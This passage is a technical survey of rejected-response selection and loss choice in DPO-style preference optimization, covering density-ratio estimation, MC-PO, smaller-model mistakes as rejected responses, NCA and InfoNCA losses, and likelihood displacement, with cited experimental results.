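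An older argument comes from NCE, where the advice is to choose noise close to the data. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) still gives this advice. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) used the term "density chasm" for the failure mentioned earlier, in which a classifier separates distant distributions almost perfectly but estimates their ratio badly. They trained a classifier with one adjustable parameter to tell a very narrow normal distribution from a broad one. The classifier could represent the true ratio exactly, and a grid search found the best parameter value, yet with 10,000 samples the estimate was far off. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

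Even unlimited data doesn't remove the difficulty. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, study two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means are a distance R apart. The loss starts at log 2 and has its minimum near exp(−R²/8), which is about four millionths when R = 10. A good estimate requires bringing the loss down to almost exactly this minimum, but the loss is so flat there that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes needs exponentially many steps. Rescaling every gradient to the same length solves the problem in this example. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, also rescales its steps, so the difficulty may be smaller for language models than this result suggests.

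Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two distributions, estimate the density ratio between each pair of neighbors, and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier is trained on samples from its own pair of neighboring datasets but must then score samples from the original two distributions.

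None of this means that the noise should copy the data. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, ask which noise distribution gives the most accurate estimate for a fixed number of samples. When noise samples vastly outnumber data, or when the noise is already very close to the data, the answer is

p_n(u) ∝ p_d(u) · ‖g(u)‖,

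where g(u) says how much the log-density at u changes when the model's parameters change, and the norm gives more weight to parameters that are hard to estimate. The best noise is thus common where the data are common *and* where a change in the model would show. For estimating the variance of a normal distribution, this noise has zero density at exactly one standard deviation from the mean, because a small change in the variance doesn't affect the density there. If the noise has to be normal too, the best choice with equal numbers of data and noise samples has 3.84 times the variance of the data.

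These results don't apply directly to rejected responses. In NCE, the data distribution is the target whatever the noise, but with source-labeled pairs, the target also depends on the source of the rejected responses. NCE can still recover the data distribution when the noise distribution matches it exactly, whereas DPO has nothing to learn if the rejected responses come from the same distribution as the chosen ones. We can therefore use the theory to judge how accurately a dataset lets us estimate log(p+/p−), but not whether that log-ratio is worth learning.

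### Picking candidates by their current score

Chen, Liu and colleagues' algorithm, MC-PO (Monte-Carlo-based preference optimization), changes which response the model sees as rejected while training is under way. For each prompt, it starts with the chosen response y_0 and L candidates from a proposal distribution μ. It then computes each response's implicit reward s_i under the current model and gives response i the weight

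w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

Finally, the method draws one response with these probabilities, uses it as the rejected response, and takes an ordinary DPO step. The pool includes the chosen response y_0, so the draw sometimes returns y_0, and that pair has no effect on the model. At the start all scores are zero, so the draw is uniform. Later it favors candidates that training has made more probable relative to the reference model.

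In two of the three main experiments, the candidates came from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses to each prompt from various language models. These experiments used the top-ranked response as the chosen one, dropped the second, and kept the other five as candidates. In the third, the model wrote six responses itself and a larger model picked the best. The baseline was DPO with a randomly picked candidate.

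| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO, random candidate | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Nectar | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 |
| | Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Nectar | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 |
| | Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, own responses | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 |
| | Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

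The numbers are win rates according to a judge model, with the standard deviation over three runs. MC-PO has the higher win rate in every comparison, but its largest gains are over a baseline whose results varied a lot from run to run. The gains are smaller when all candidates come from one model, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the candidates being too similar.

Always picking the lowest-scoring candidate gave worse and more variable results than MC-PO. Always picking the highest-scoring one did about as well as MC-PO when all five candidates were available, but both methods got worse when the researchers removed the better-ranked candidates. So on open-ended instructions, fairly good rejected responses were more useful than bad ones. Pairing each chosen response with every candidate took four times as long to train and performed worse than MC-PO, scoring 34.2 and 59.6 for the Llama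 model.

Chen and colleagues added to each pool of candidates a copy of the chosen response with two tokens swapped. Using such copies for every rejected response had ruined a model. The Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate was 23.6% when rejected responses were picked at random from the pool and 29.0% when they were picked by MC-PO. MC-PO apparently picked the swapped copies less often than random picking did, even though their wording was closer to the chosen response than any other candidate's.

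Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, reach a related conclusion about pairs that people label: comparing near-duplicates provides little information about how the model should change, however many labels one collects. High probability under the reference model doesn't make a response informative either. In their simulations, choosing pairs according to those probabilities did poorly and hardly improved with a larger labeling budget.

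Recommender systems give some further evidence, although their "responses" are catalog items. In *Mult-DPO* (2026), drawing rejected items from the current model at the start of each pass through the data improved recommendations. *DynamicPO* (2026) reports that adding more rejected items eventually makes recommendations worse, because the many easy ones outweigh the few near the boundary.

### Smaller models' mistakes against the student's own

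Cai and colleagues tested the most natural source of hard rejected responses, the mistakes of the model being trained. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on GPT-4o's correct solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then trained it using DPO with β = 0.1 on another 24,248 problems. In the DPO stage, the chosen response was a correct GPT-4o program and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one unit test. For each model, they varied only the source of the failing programs.

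The table gives the percentage of sampled programs that passed the tests for 5,000 held-out problems. "Own" means the student, either before or after it learned to imitate GPT-4o.

| Student | Before DPO | More imitation instead | Own, original | Own, after imitation | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 57.4 to 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 61.6 to 62.6 |
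| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.7 to 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 66.7 to 67.5 |

In all 18 combinations, training against programs from a smaller Qwen model worked better than both versions of training against the student's own mistakes. The smaller models also used 2 to 108 times less compute to generate the programs than the original student did. Training the 7B and 14B students against their own mistakes made them worse than they were before training.

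The results for mathematics are similar but less clear. The chosen solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. With mistakes from smaller Qwen models as the rejected responses, the 14B student scored 82.0 to 83.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 81.3 and 80.9% with its own mistakes. The 72B student scored 91.8% with its own mistakes, 92.7% with those from one smaller Qwen model, and slightly less than 91.8% with those from each of the other three.

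When the 14B student always took the most likely next token, training against its own mistakes after imitation raised its success rate from 61.7 to 63.3%. When it sampled its programs, the rate fell from 60.2 to 58.2%, although the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 72.4 to 73.7%. The training seems to have made the student more erratic rather than less able, which is plausible because these pairs lower the probability of programs that it typically writes. Sampling at a lower temperature might reverse part of the drop.

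Cai and colleagues mixed mistakes from Llama 3.2 1B and the original 14B student to check that the effect varies smoothly with the source. As Llama's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points, the student's success rate rose from 59.73% to 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and 63.28%. Replacing the first quarter of the student's mistakes produced about half of the total gain, so a developer who already has a dataset of these mistakes could improve it by replacing only some of them.

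### Gibberish, shuffled code and programs for other problems

Next, for each student, the researchers damaged one smaller model's incorrect programs in stages. They first reassigned the programs to other problems, renaming the main function to match and keeping only programs that failed the new tests. Then they shuffled the tokens of the reassigned programs. The last control was gibberish of the same length.

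| Student | More imitation | Gibberish | Shuffled programs | Programs for other problems | Programs for the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected responses helped the three larger students barely more than further imitation of the chosen programs did. This is because gibberish is so improbable as a program that the density ratio is enormous for every real program, correct or wrong, so the pairs don't teach the student to prefer one real program to another. These runs also lowered the implicit reward of the rejected responses the most, so a wide reward margin is little evidence that the pairs are useful.

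Rejected programs written for other problems did better than gibberish at every size. With these programs, p− no longer depends on the prompt, so the learned reward compares the teacher's solution with the smaller model's faulty code in general, including habits that matter for any problem. Shuffled programs kept between 40 and 93% of this advantage over gibberish. The student can learn from them only which tokens the teacher uses more or less often than the smaller model, so part of the benefit has little to do with understanding specific mistakes.

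### A bound on the gain from a new source

Cai and colleagues also analyze how one rejected source can beat another. They treat the network as linear near its starting point and look at the direction in which a small update would most improve the task score. Replacing a comparison source with a new source Q changes the first update. Let a be the average size of this change along the useful direction, and let c be the share of it that points the wrong way. Then the final gain in the task score satisfies

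gain ≥ K · a · (1 − 2c) − E.

K is proportional to β and to the total length of the training steps, and E grows with the square of that length. A new source therefore helps if less than half of its push points the wrong way and training is short enough for E to stay small. Cai and colleagues say that a and c can't be observed directly, so they used the bound to suggest experiments rather than to predict their results. For example, a(1 − 2c) for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the two sources, so they expected performance to rise with Llama's share.

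Their illustration shows why a near miss can be a poor training example. The task is to return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another, the near miss, fails only when every number is negative, because it then returns zero. Training against the smallest-number program pushes the student towards picking the largest number. The near miss also picks the largest number, so that feature cancels out, and training against it only teaches the student not to return zero for lists of negative numbers. The near miss is still the better example if the student already picks the largest number nearly every time but often mishandles those lists.

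The same linear picture shows why samples from the reference model give a weak gradient at first. When a model samples a response from its own distribution, the average gradient of that response's log-probability is zero, because the probabilities must sum to one. Selecting only wrong programs means the average is no longer exactly zero, but Cai and colleagues still found that the 14B student's own mistakes after imitation gave the weakest average gradient of all their sources. Gradient strength doesn't explain everything, though, because the original 14B model's mistakes led to worse results than the smaller models' mistakes did, even though the gradients were about equally strong.

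### Selecting by likelihood under the reference model

Cai and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the student's own mistakes are too likely under the reference model. For each student, sources whose programs were more likely under the reference model led to lower success rates, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97 over five to eight sources. To test this directly, they drew eight candidates per problem from each source and scored them by average log-probability per token under the 14B student's reference model. They built three datasets: one favoring unlikely candidates, one chosen at random, and one favoring likely candidates. They kept a problem only if its three selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and differed by at most 32 tokens in length.

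| Source of mistakes | Unlikely favored | Random | Likely favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 63.3 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| The original 14B student | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |

Favoring unlikely candidates worked better than favoring likely ones for all five sources. The difference was largest for the 1.5B model (63.14% against 61.88%) and around half a point for the others.

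However, likelihood can't be the main reason that smaller models' mistakes work better. The unlikely selection from the 14B student and the random selection from the 3B model have the same average log-probability per token, −0.363, but they led to success rates of 59.9% and 62.9%. In the full dataset, the 7B model's programs were slightly more likely under the reference than the original 14B student's, yet their result was two points higher.

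### Selection changes what the model converges to

Selecting rejected responses also changes p−, and therefore the point that training converges to. The two derivations here appear in neither paper. They assume, as before, independent draws and a model that can fit any ratio.

Suppose a developer keeps rejected responses with probability proportional to exp(−γs), where s is a response's score under the reference model and a positive γ favors unlikely responses. The new rejected distribution is proportional to p− · exp(−γs), so the learned reward becomes

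log(p+/p−) + γs + constant.

The model now gets an extra reward for writing text that is likely under the reference model. With γ = 1 and β = 0.1, the ideal optimum multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000 for each standard deviation of s. Training on Cai and colleagues' data can't reach this optimum, since correct programs appear only as chosen responses and wrong ones only as rejected, but the effect should have the same direction.

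This suggests another explanation for their result. A reward for likely text concentrates the model on its most typical outputs, much as a lower sampling temperature does. This can raise the success rate of sampled programs even if the student has learned nothing new about programming. Using greedy decoding to compare the selected datasets would help separate the two explanations. In open-ended writing, the same reward would favor stock phrases like "It depends on how you like it."

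Hard selection has a different effect. Write f for the model's implicit reward, and suppose that the developer draws each rejected response from a large pool in proportion to its current score, so that p− ∝ μ · exp(f). For any given p−, the optimal reward is log(p+/p−) plus a constant. Training settles when f is optimal for the rejected distribution that f itself produces, which means f = log(p+/μ) − f + constant, or

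f = ½ log(p+/μ) + constant.

The model learns half the reward that it would learn from unselected samples of μ, because the method counts hardness twice. High-scoring candidates enter more pairs, and each of those pairs also gets a larger gradient weight. If the chosen response stays in the pool, as in MC-PO, this result holds for a pool of any size. At this reward, training pushes response a above response b exactly as hard as it pushes b above a.

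Halving the reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged and has the same effect on the final model as doubling β. In the earlier egg example, with μ as the rejected source, DPO at β = 0.1 made the short answer about 62 billion times as likely as the long one. With hard selection, the short answer is about 250,000 times as likely. When MC-PO beats DPO at the same β, part of the gain may therefore come from the less extreme optimum. Comparing MC-PO with DPO at twice the β would show how much.

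### Good answers among the rejected

Some of the candidates that score closest to the chosen response are just as good. A source-labeled dataset can still include them as rejected responses, because it labels responses by where they came from and doesn't check their quality. Selecting rejected responses for hardness makes this more common.

In the earlier example of ornate and plain answers, the chosen source was correct 90% of the time and the rejected source 60%, so being correct multiplied the density ratio by 6. Selecting rejected responses by the model's current score moves their distribution halfway towards the chosen one on a logarithmic scale, so 79% of them are correct. Being correct then multiplies the ratio by only 2.4. The model still learns to prefer correct answers, because they are still more common among the chosen responses, but the preference is weaker.

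Selecting rejected responses with an outside scorer can do worse. If a developer draws eight candidates and a strong judge picks the best one as the rejected response, that response is correct whenever any of the eight is. This happens in 99.9% of cases, more often than the chosen response is correct, so training rewards wrong answers by a factor of about 170. Even milder selection weakens the reward for correctness but not the reward for style, so if the chosen source has a distinctive style, style becomes a larger part of what the model learns.

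Researchers who use hard rejected responses usually guard against this. Chen and colleagues dropped the second-ranked response from every Nectar prompt to reduce noise in the pairs. Cai and colleagues ran unit tests on every program. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, built a mathematics verifier that scores solutions on six types of error, such as a wrong formula, a missing step or an incorrect final answer. They used it to find nearly correct but flawed solutions that a small model wrote with confidence.

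### Verified errors and open-ended text

Cai and colleagues provide the best evidence for programming and mathematics, because they changed only the rejected responses and repeated the comparison at four model sizes. A developer with a reliable checker can start by using a smaller model's wrong answers to the same prompts as rejected responses, since they take less compute to generate than the student's own. All the students came from the Qwen2.5 family and trained once on fixed pairs with a much stronger teacher, so the result doesn't rule out self-play, which draws new responses from the improved model in every round.

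Lu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their 1.5B models improved more on two mathematics benchmarks when the rejected solutions were nearly correct than when they were picked at random. But the researchers also weighted the pairs, giving *more* weight to solutions that the model finds improbable or whose final answer it is unsure of. The improvement can't be credited to hardness alone, because the experiment combines selecting confident mistakes with a weighting that partly favors less confident ones.

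For open-ended text, no test can confirm that a smaller model's answer is wrong, and even a 0.5B model may explain correctly how to boil an egg. Delta learning showed that smaller models' responses can still work as rejected ones in general instruction tuning, but its pairs differed in length and formatting as well as quality. Making the rejected response close to the chosen one helps mainly by removing these other differences. For example, the rejected answer "Sixteen minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water" differs from the chosen one only in the cooking time.

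MC-PO's results also come from open-ended text, and they favor hard rejected responses, but a judge had already ranked all of its candidates below the chosen response. The results therefore support choosing the hardest response among those known to be worse, but not from an unjudged pool, where a high score may mean that the answer is good. A developer without a judge would do better to match length and style across the pairs, pick at random among the remaining candidates, and have someone read a sample of them to estimate how many are as good as the chosen response.

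## Choosing a loss that compares responses or scores them singly

A developer who has the pairs still has to choose a loss. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, while a binary loss scores each response on its own, as chosen or rejected. The two losses can converge to different models on the same pairs. They also affect the probability of the chosen response differently, and this probability often falls during DPO training.

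### Three losses and their optima

In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues derive one loss of each kind from NCE. Write s(y) for the implicit reward, β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The pairwise loss is then

−log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)).

The two new losses take K responses to the same prompt, each with a rating r_i, and turn the ratings into weights w_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α). InfoNCA extends the pairwise loss to K responses:

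−Σ_i w_i log [exp s(y_i) / Σ_j exp s(y_j)].

NCA is the binary loss:

−Σ_i { w_i log σ(s(y_i)) + (1/K) log σ(−s(y_i)) }.

In NCA, the first term raises the implicit reward of highly rated responses, and the second lowers the implicit reward of every response.

As α approaches zero, the best response gets all the weight. Source-labeled data have no ratings, so this is the case that applies to them, with a weight of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rest. InfoNCA with K = 2 is then the DPO loss, and NCA becomes

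−log σ(s(y_w)) − ½ log σ(−s(y_w)) − ½ log σ(−s(y_l)).

If all the responses come from the reference model, the ideal implicit reward under InfoNCA is r/α + C(x), where C(x) can take any value for each prompt. NCA fixes C(x) at −log E[exp(r/α)], where E is the average over the reference model's responses. The proof that this value makes the model's probabilities sum to one assumes β = 1, but the experiments mostly use β = 0.01 or 0.1.

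### Normalization with two responses

The simplest binary loss for source-labeled pairs is −log σ(s(y_w)) − log σ(−s(y_l)). If the rewards could take any values, its only optimum would be s = log(p+/p−). But a language model's probabilities sum to one, so its implicit rewards must satisfy Σ π_ref exp(s/β) = 1. Adding a constant to every reward can meet this condition without changing the pairwise loss, but it changes the binary loss.

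Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with π_ref = (0.5, 0.5), p+ = (0.8, 0.2) and p− = (0.4, 0.6). Multiplying π_ref by the density ratio p+/p− gives 1 and 0.17, which add up to 1.17. With β = 1, the pairwise loss is minimized when these values are rescaled to 0.86 and 0.14, which keeps the odds at 6 to 1. The binary loss can't match both original values because probabilities must add up to 1, and its minimum is at 0.84 and 0.16.

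| Loss | Optimum, β = 1 | Odds, β = 1 | Odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.86, 0.14 | 6 | 60 million |
| Simple binary | 0.84, 0.16 | 5.4 | 118,000 |
| NCA with K = 2 | 0.73, 0.27 | 2.7 | 2,000 |

The gap is much larger with β = 0.1. The better response can at most double its probability, from 0.5 to 1, so its implicit reward can't exceed 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. Its ideal reward under the binary loss is 0.69, so only the worse response can reach its ideal reward.

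NCA moves the model less than the simple binary loss because its penalty also covers the chosen response. This suits rated data, where all K responses come from the reference model. With source-labeled pairs, however, the noise becomes an equal mixture of p+ and p−. The ideal reward is then log[2p+/(p+ + p−)], which never exceeds log 2, however large the density ratio p+/p− is. A developer can avoid this limit by leaving the chosen response out of the penalty and giving the rejected one full weight.

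The pairwise and simple binary losses agree when p− = π_ref and β = 1, because π_ref · p+/p− is then p+, which sums to one. With the same p− and a smaller β, the product always sums to more than one unless p+ and p− are identical. Self-play can make p− equal π_ref, and the self-play method SPACE uses a binary loss.

Another fix is to add to s a trainable constant for each prompt. Ma and Collins discuss this for models that predict the next word. In 2012, Mnih and Teh gave each context its own constant, then found that setting all the constants to zero worked well. Their models could compensate by adjusting their scores freely, but DPO's implicit reward can't, because the softmax has already normalized the probabilities.

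### Several rejected responses per prompt

Adding rejected responses from the same source makes the estimate less noisy without changing the ideal optimum of the pairwise loss. Adding responses from a different source does change the optimum, because it changes p−.

The reduction in noise is easiest to calculate when the chosen and rejected responses come from nearly identical sources. A chosen response with K rejected ones then provides K/(K + 1) of the information that maximum likelihood would extract from it, or half with one rejected response and three quarters with three. But two ordinary pairs take about as much compute as one chosen response with three rejected ones, and they provide 2 × ½ = 1 instead of ¾. Extra rejected responses are therefore mainly useful when chosen ones are scarce.

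With a binary loss, the number of rejected responses can change the optimum. If each of K rejected responses has full weight, the ideal reward falls by log K, and the loss has no free constant to absorb the shift. Dividing the rejected terms by K prevents this. In NCA, the upper limit on the reward rises from log 2 for a pair to log K for one chosen response among K in total.

Chen, He and colleagues tested the effect on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. They always kept the best response and varied how many of the others they used. Using three others instead of one raised InfoNCA's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point conversation benchmark, from 7.38 to 7.63, and NCA's from 7.32 to 7.52. On AlpacaEval, InfoNCA rose from 90.7 to 92.4 and NCA from 89.9 to 90.3. At their default α of 0.01, a response rated half a point higher than another gets practically all the weight,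 so the gains probably come from the additional responses and not from the size of the rating differences.

A developer may not need a new loss to use the extra responses. The researchers also trained DPO on three separate pairs per prompt, each with the same chosen response. In human comparisons with ordinary DPO, this model won 58.1% of the time, about the same as InfoNCA (56.9%) and NCA (59.4%). Its MT-Bench score, however, was slightly below ordinary DPO's. Chen, Liu and colleagues also found that win rates barely changed as the number of random rejected responses rose from one to three, which suggests that the benefit of extra responses is small.

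### Chosen responses and reasoning

The choice between a pairwise and a binary loss made a bigger difference on reasoning tasks. Chen, He and colleagues trained two Mistral models on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for mathematics, programming and logic, and tested them on eight benchmarks. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell with DPO, the pairwise loss, and rose with NCA, the binary one.

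| Model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, average | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, SVAMP (arithmetic) | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |

NCA's large gain on the 7B model may be partly due to imitation. NCA directly rewards a higher probability for UltraInteract's chosen responses, and the researchers had already fine-tuned the larger model on those responses, but not the 7B model. The larger model gained only 1.6 points with NCA. DPO made the larger model 6.2 points worse, which is a clearer result. Both losses used β = 0.1, at which their ideal optima differ, so part of DPO's harm may come from a more extreme target. Running DPO with a larger β would help separate the effect of the target from that of the loss itself.

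### Why the pairwise loss lets both probabilities fall

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. The DPO loss for a single pair does not prevent this. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 10 and that of the rejected response falls by 20, the loss is the same as if the chosen response's had risen by 5 and the rejected response's had fallen by 5.

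Sometimes the ideal optimum requires displacement. Suppose fine-tuning has already made the reference model match the chosen responses exactly, so that π_ref = p+. No distribution gives samples from p+ a higher average log-probability than p+ does, so any change to the model's distribution during preference training lowers that average. A small β can also lower it. In the earlier table of three egg answers, with π_ref = p−, the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls by 1.3 when β = 0.1 but rises slightly when β = 1.

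Limited data are another cause, because when each pair occurs only once, training can bring the loss close to zero just by lowering the probability of the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows this by plotting the loss for a chosen response with a reference probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, so does the loss, at any nonzero probability of the chosen response.

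### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, using single-token responses. The prompts came from a dataset of statements that the model has to agree or disagree with. The table shows the largest fall in the probability of the preferred token during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
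|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |

The last row is the most surprising, since a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to write "Yes". A language model scores each token by taking the product of an internal state and the token's vector, W. Razin and colleagues show that training raises the log-probability of another token z in proportion to the inner product of W(z) with W(No) − W(Never). The shared negative meaning of "No" and "Never" largely cancels in this difference, and what remains can point in almost any direction, including towards "Yes".

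For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. To compute it, they summed the states over all the tokens of each response, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell further for pairs with higher scores, and rose for the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict this fall. Two answers that differ only in "six" and "sixteen" may therefore be safe to train on. Computing the score takes only one pass over the dataset.

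Displacement sharply reduced refusals when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model and used a judge that preferred refusals to other answers. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again.

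### Competing explanations

The similarity account overlaps with a more general one based on gradients. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the rate of change of the chosen log-probability as

d_w ‖g_w‖² − d_l · c · ‖g_w‖ ‖g_l‖.

Here g_w and g_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, c is the cosine of the angle between them, and d_w and d_l are the loss's weights on the two responses. DPO weights them equally, so the chosen response becomes less likely whenever c‖g_l‖ is greater than ‖g_w‖. This happens, for example, when c = 0.8 and the rejected gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one. In that case, lowering the rejected response's probability without lowering the chosen one's would require a ratio d_w/d_l between 1.2 and 1.9.

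The simple binary loss corrects itself to some extent. With β = 1, its weights are σ(−s(y_w)) and σ(s(y_l)). Both are ½ at the start, so the first step differs from DPO's only in size. If both implicit rewards then fall to −2, the weight on the chosen response rises to 0.88 and the weight on the rejected one falls to 0.12. In tests on Mistral-7B, this loss kept the ratio in the required range. Scoring responses singly doesn't guarantee this, since DDRO also does so and left the range when used to train Pythia-2.8B.

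A second explanation is that, with a softmax, lowering the score of a response that is already very improbable raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the other responses have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a small step of size η changes their log-probabilities by 0.16η, −0.34η and −0.44η. Only the most likely response becomes more likely, so the chosen response becomes less likely unless it is that one. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect.

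Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the pattern in the small model Pythia-410M on a dataset of human preferences. With DPO, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85. But a single step may not describe a whole training run. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* tested whether lowering rejected responses moves the model towards the answers it gives at the end of DPO training. It found no clear effect on prompts like those in the training data. On prompts from another dataset, these updates moved the model away from its final answers early in training and towards them later.

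Won and colleagues offer almost the opposite explanation. In their view, good answers to open-ended instructions vary a great deal, so the model has to spread its probability more widely, and the chosen responses lose some of theirs because they were near the reference model's peaks. They raise the density ratio to the power 1/β, rescale it into a distribution, and estimate its entropy, a measure of spread. The entropy was between 464 and 696 nats on UltraFeedback, compared with 375 for the reference model, and between 694 and 882 on Magpie-Pro, compared with 418. The chosen responses became less likely on both datasets.

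High entropy in the ratio doesn't by itself show that the model spreads out its probability, though. If the ratio is 1 for every response, its entropy is as high as possible, yet the ideal model is identical to the reference. Measuring the entropy of the trained model's outputs would test the two explanations more directly, since squeezing should lower it and smoothing should raise it. Both explanations could also be right in different settings. Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six epochs, which gives rejected responses more time to become extremely improbable.

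Interference between pairs may also contribute to displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that updates from one pair change the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs. Interference can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues observed displacement when training on a single pair.

### Remedies and their side effects

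The most common remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The weight of this term is hard to set. Cho and colleagues note that with β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so training becomes mostly imitation. In the refusal experiment, adding such a term prevented the drop, but filtering out pairs of similar responses raised the refusal rate more.

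Cho and colleagues instead replace the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture, λπ_θ + (1 − λ)π_ref. With λ = 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so making the rejected response less likely soon stops lowering the loss. If training on a single pair lowers the loss at every step, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability.

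Mouiche and Bahi reduce the weight of a rejected response once the model assigns it a low probability. By default, this happens when the response's typical token probability falls below about 10%. They compared this method with other remedies on Pythia-410M, and the table shows the changes in log-probability.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
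| Extra fine-tuning before DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift (weaker rejected term for all pairs) | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO (squared loss) | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO (fixed targets for the rewards) | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gradient gating | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO, like DPO, depends only on the difference between the two rewards, but it caused far less displacement here. Its loss sets a finite target for the margin, so training doesn't push the margin past it. This suggests that, at least in this small model, displacement came more from an unlimited margin than from comparing responses in pairs.

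Chen, Wu and colleagues rescale the two gradients during training to keep their ratio in the required range. This raised the benchmark average of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 24.3 to 36.4, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Without rescaling, the model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%, but 37.6% on GSM8K, in line with the other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3.

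*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) uses two nested levels of optimization, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue and suggests using ambiguous pairs only as hints about the direction of improvement. These changes generally alter what training converges to, so DPO's density-ratio formula no longer applies without modification.

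### When displacement is harmless

Displacement does no harm if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones. This is likely for open-ended instructions, because a question about boiling an egg has thousands of good answers and the dataset contains only one or two of them. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

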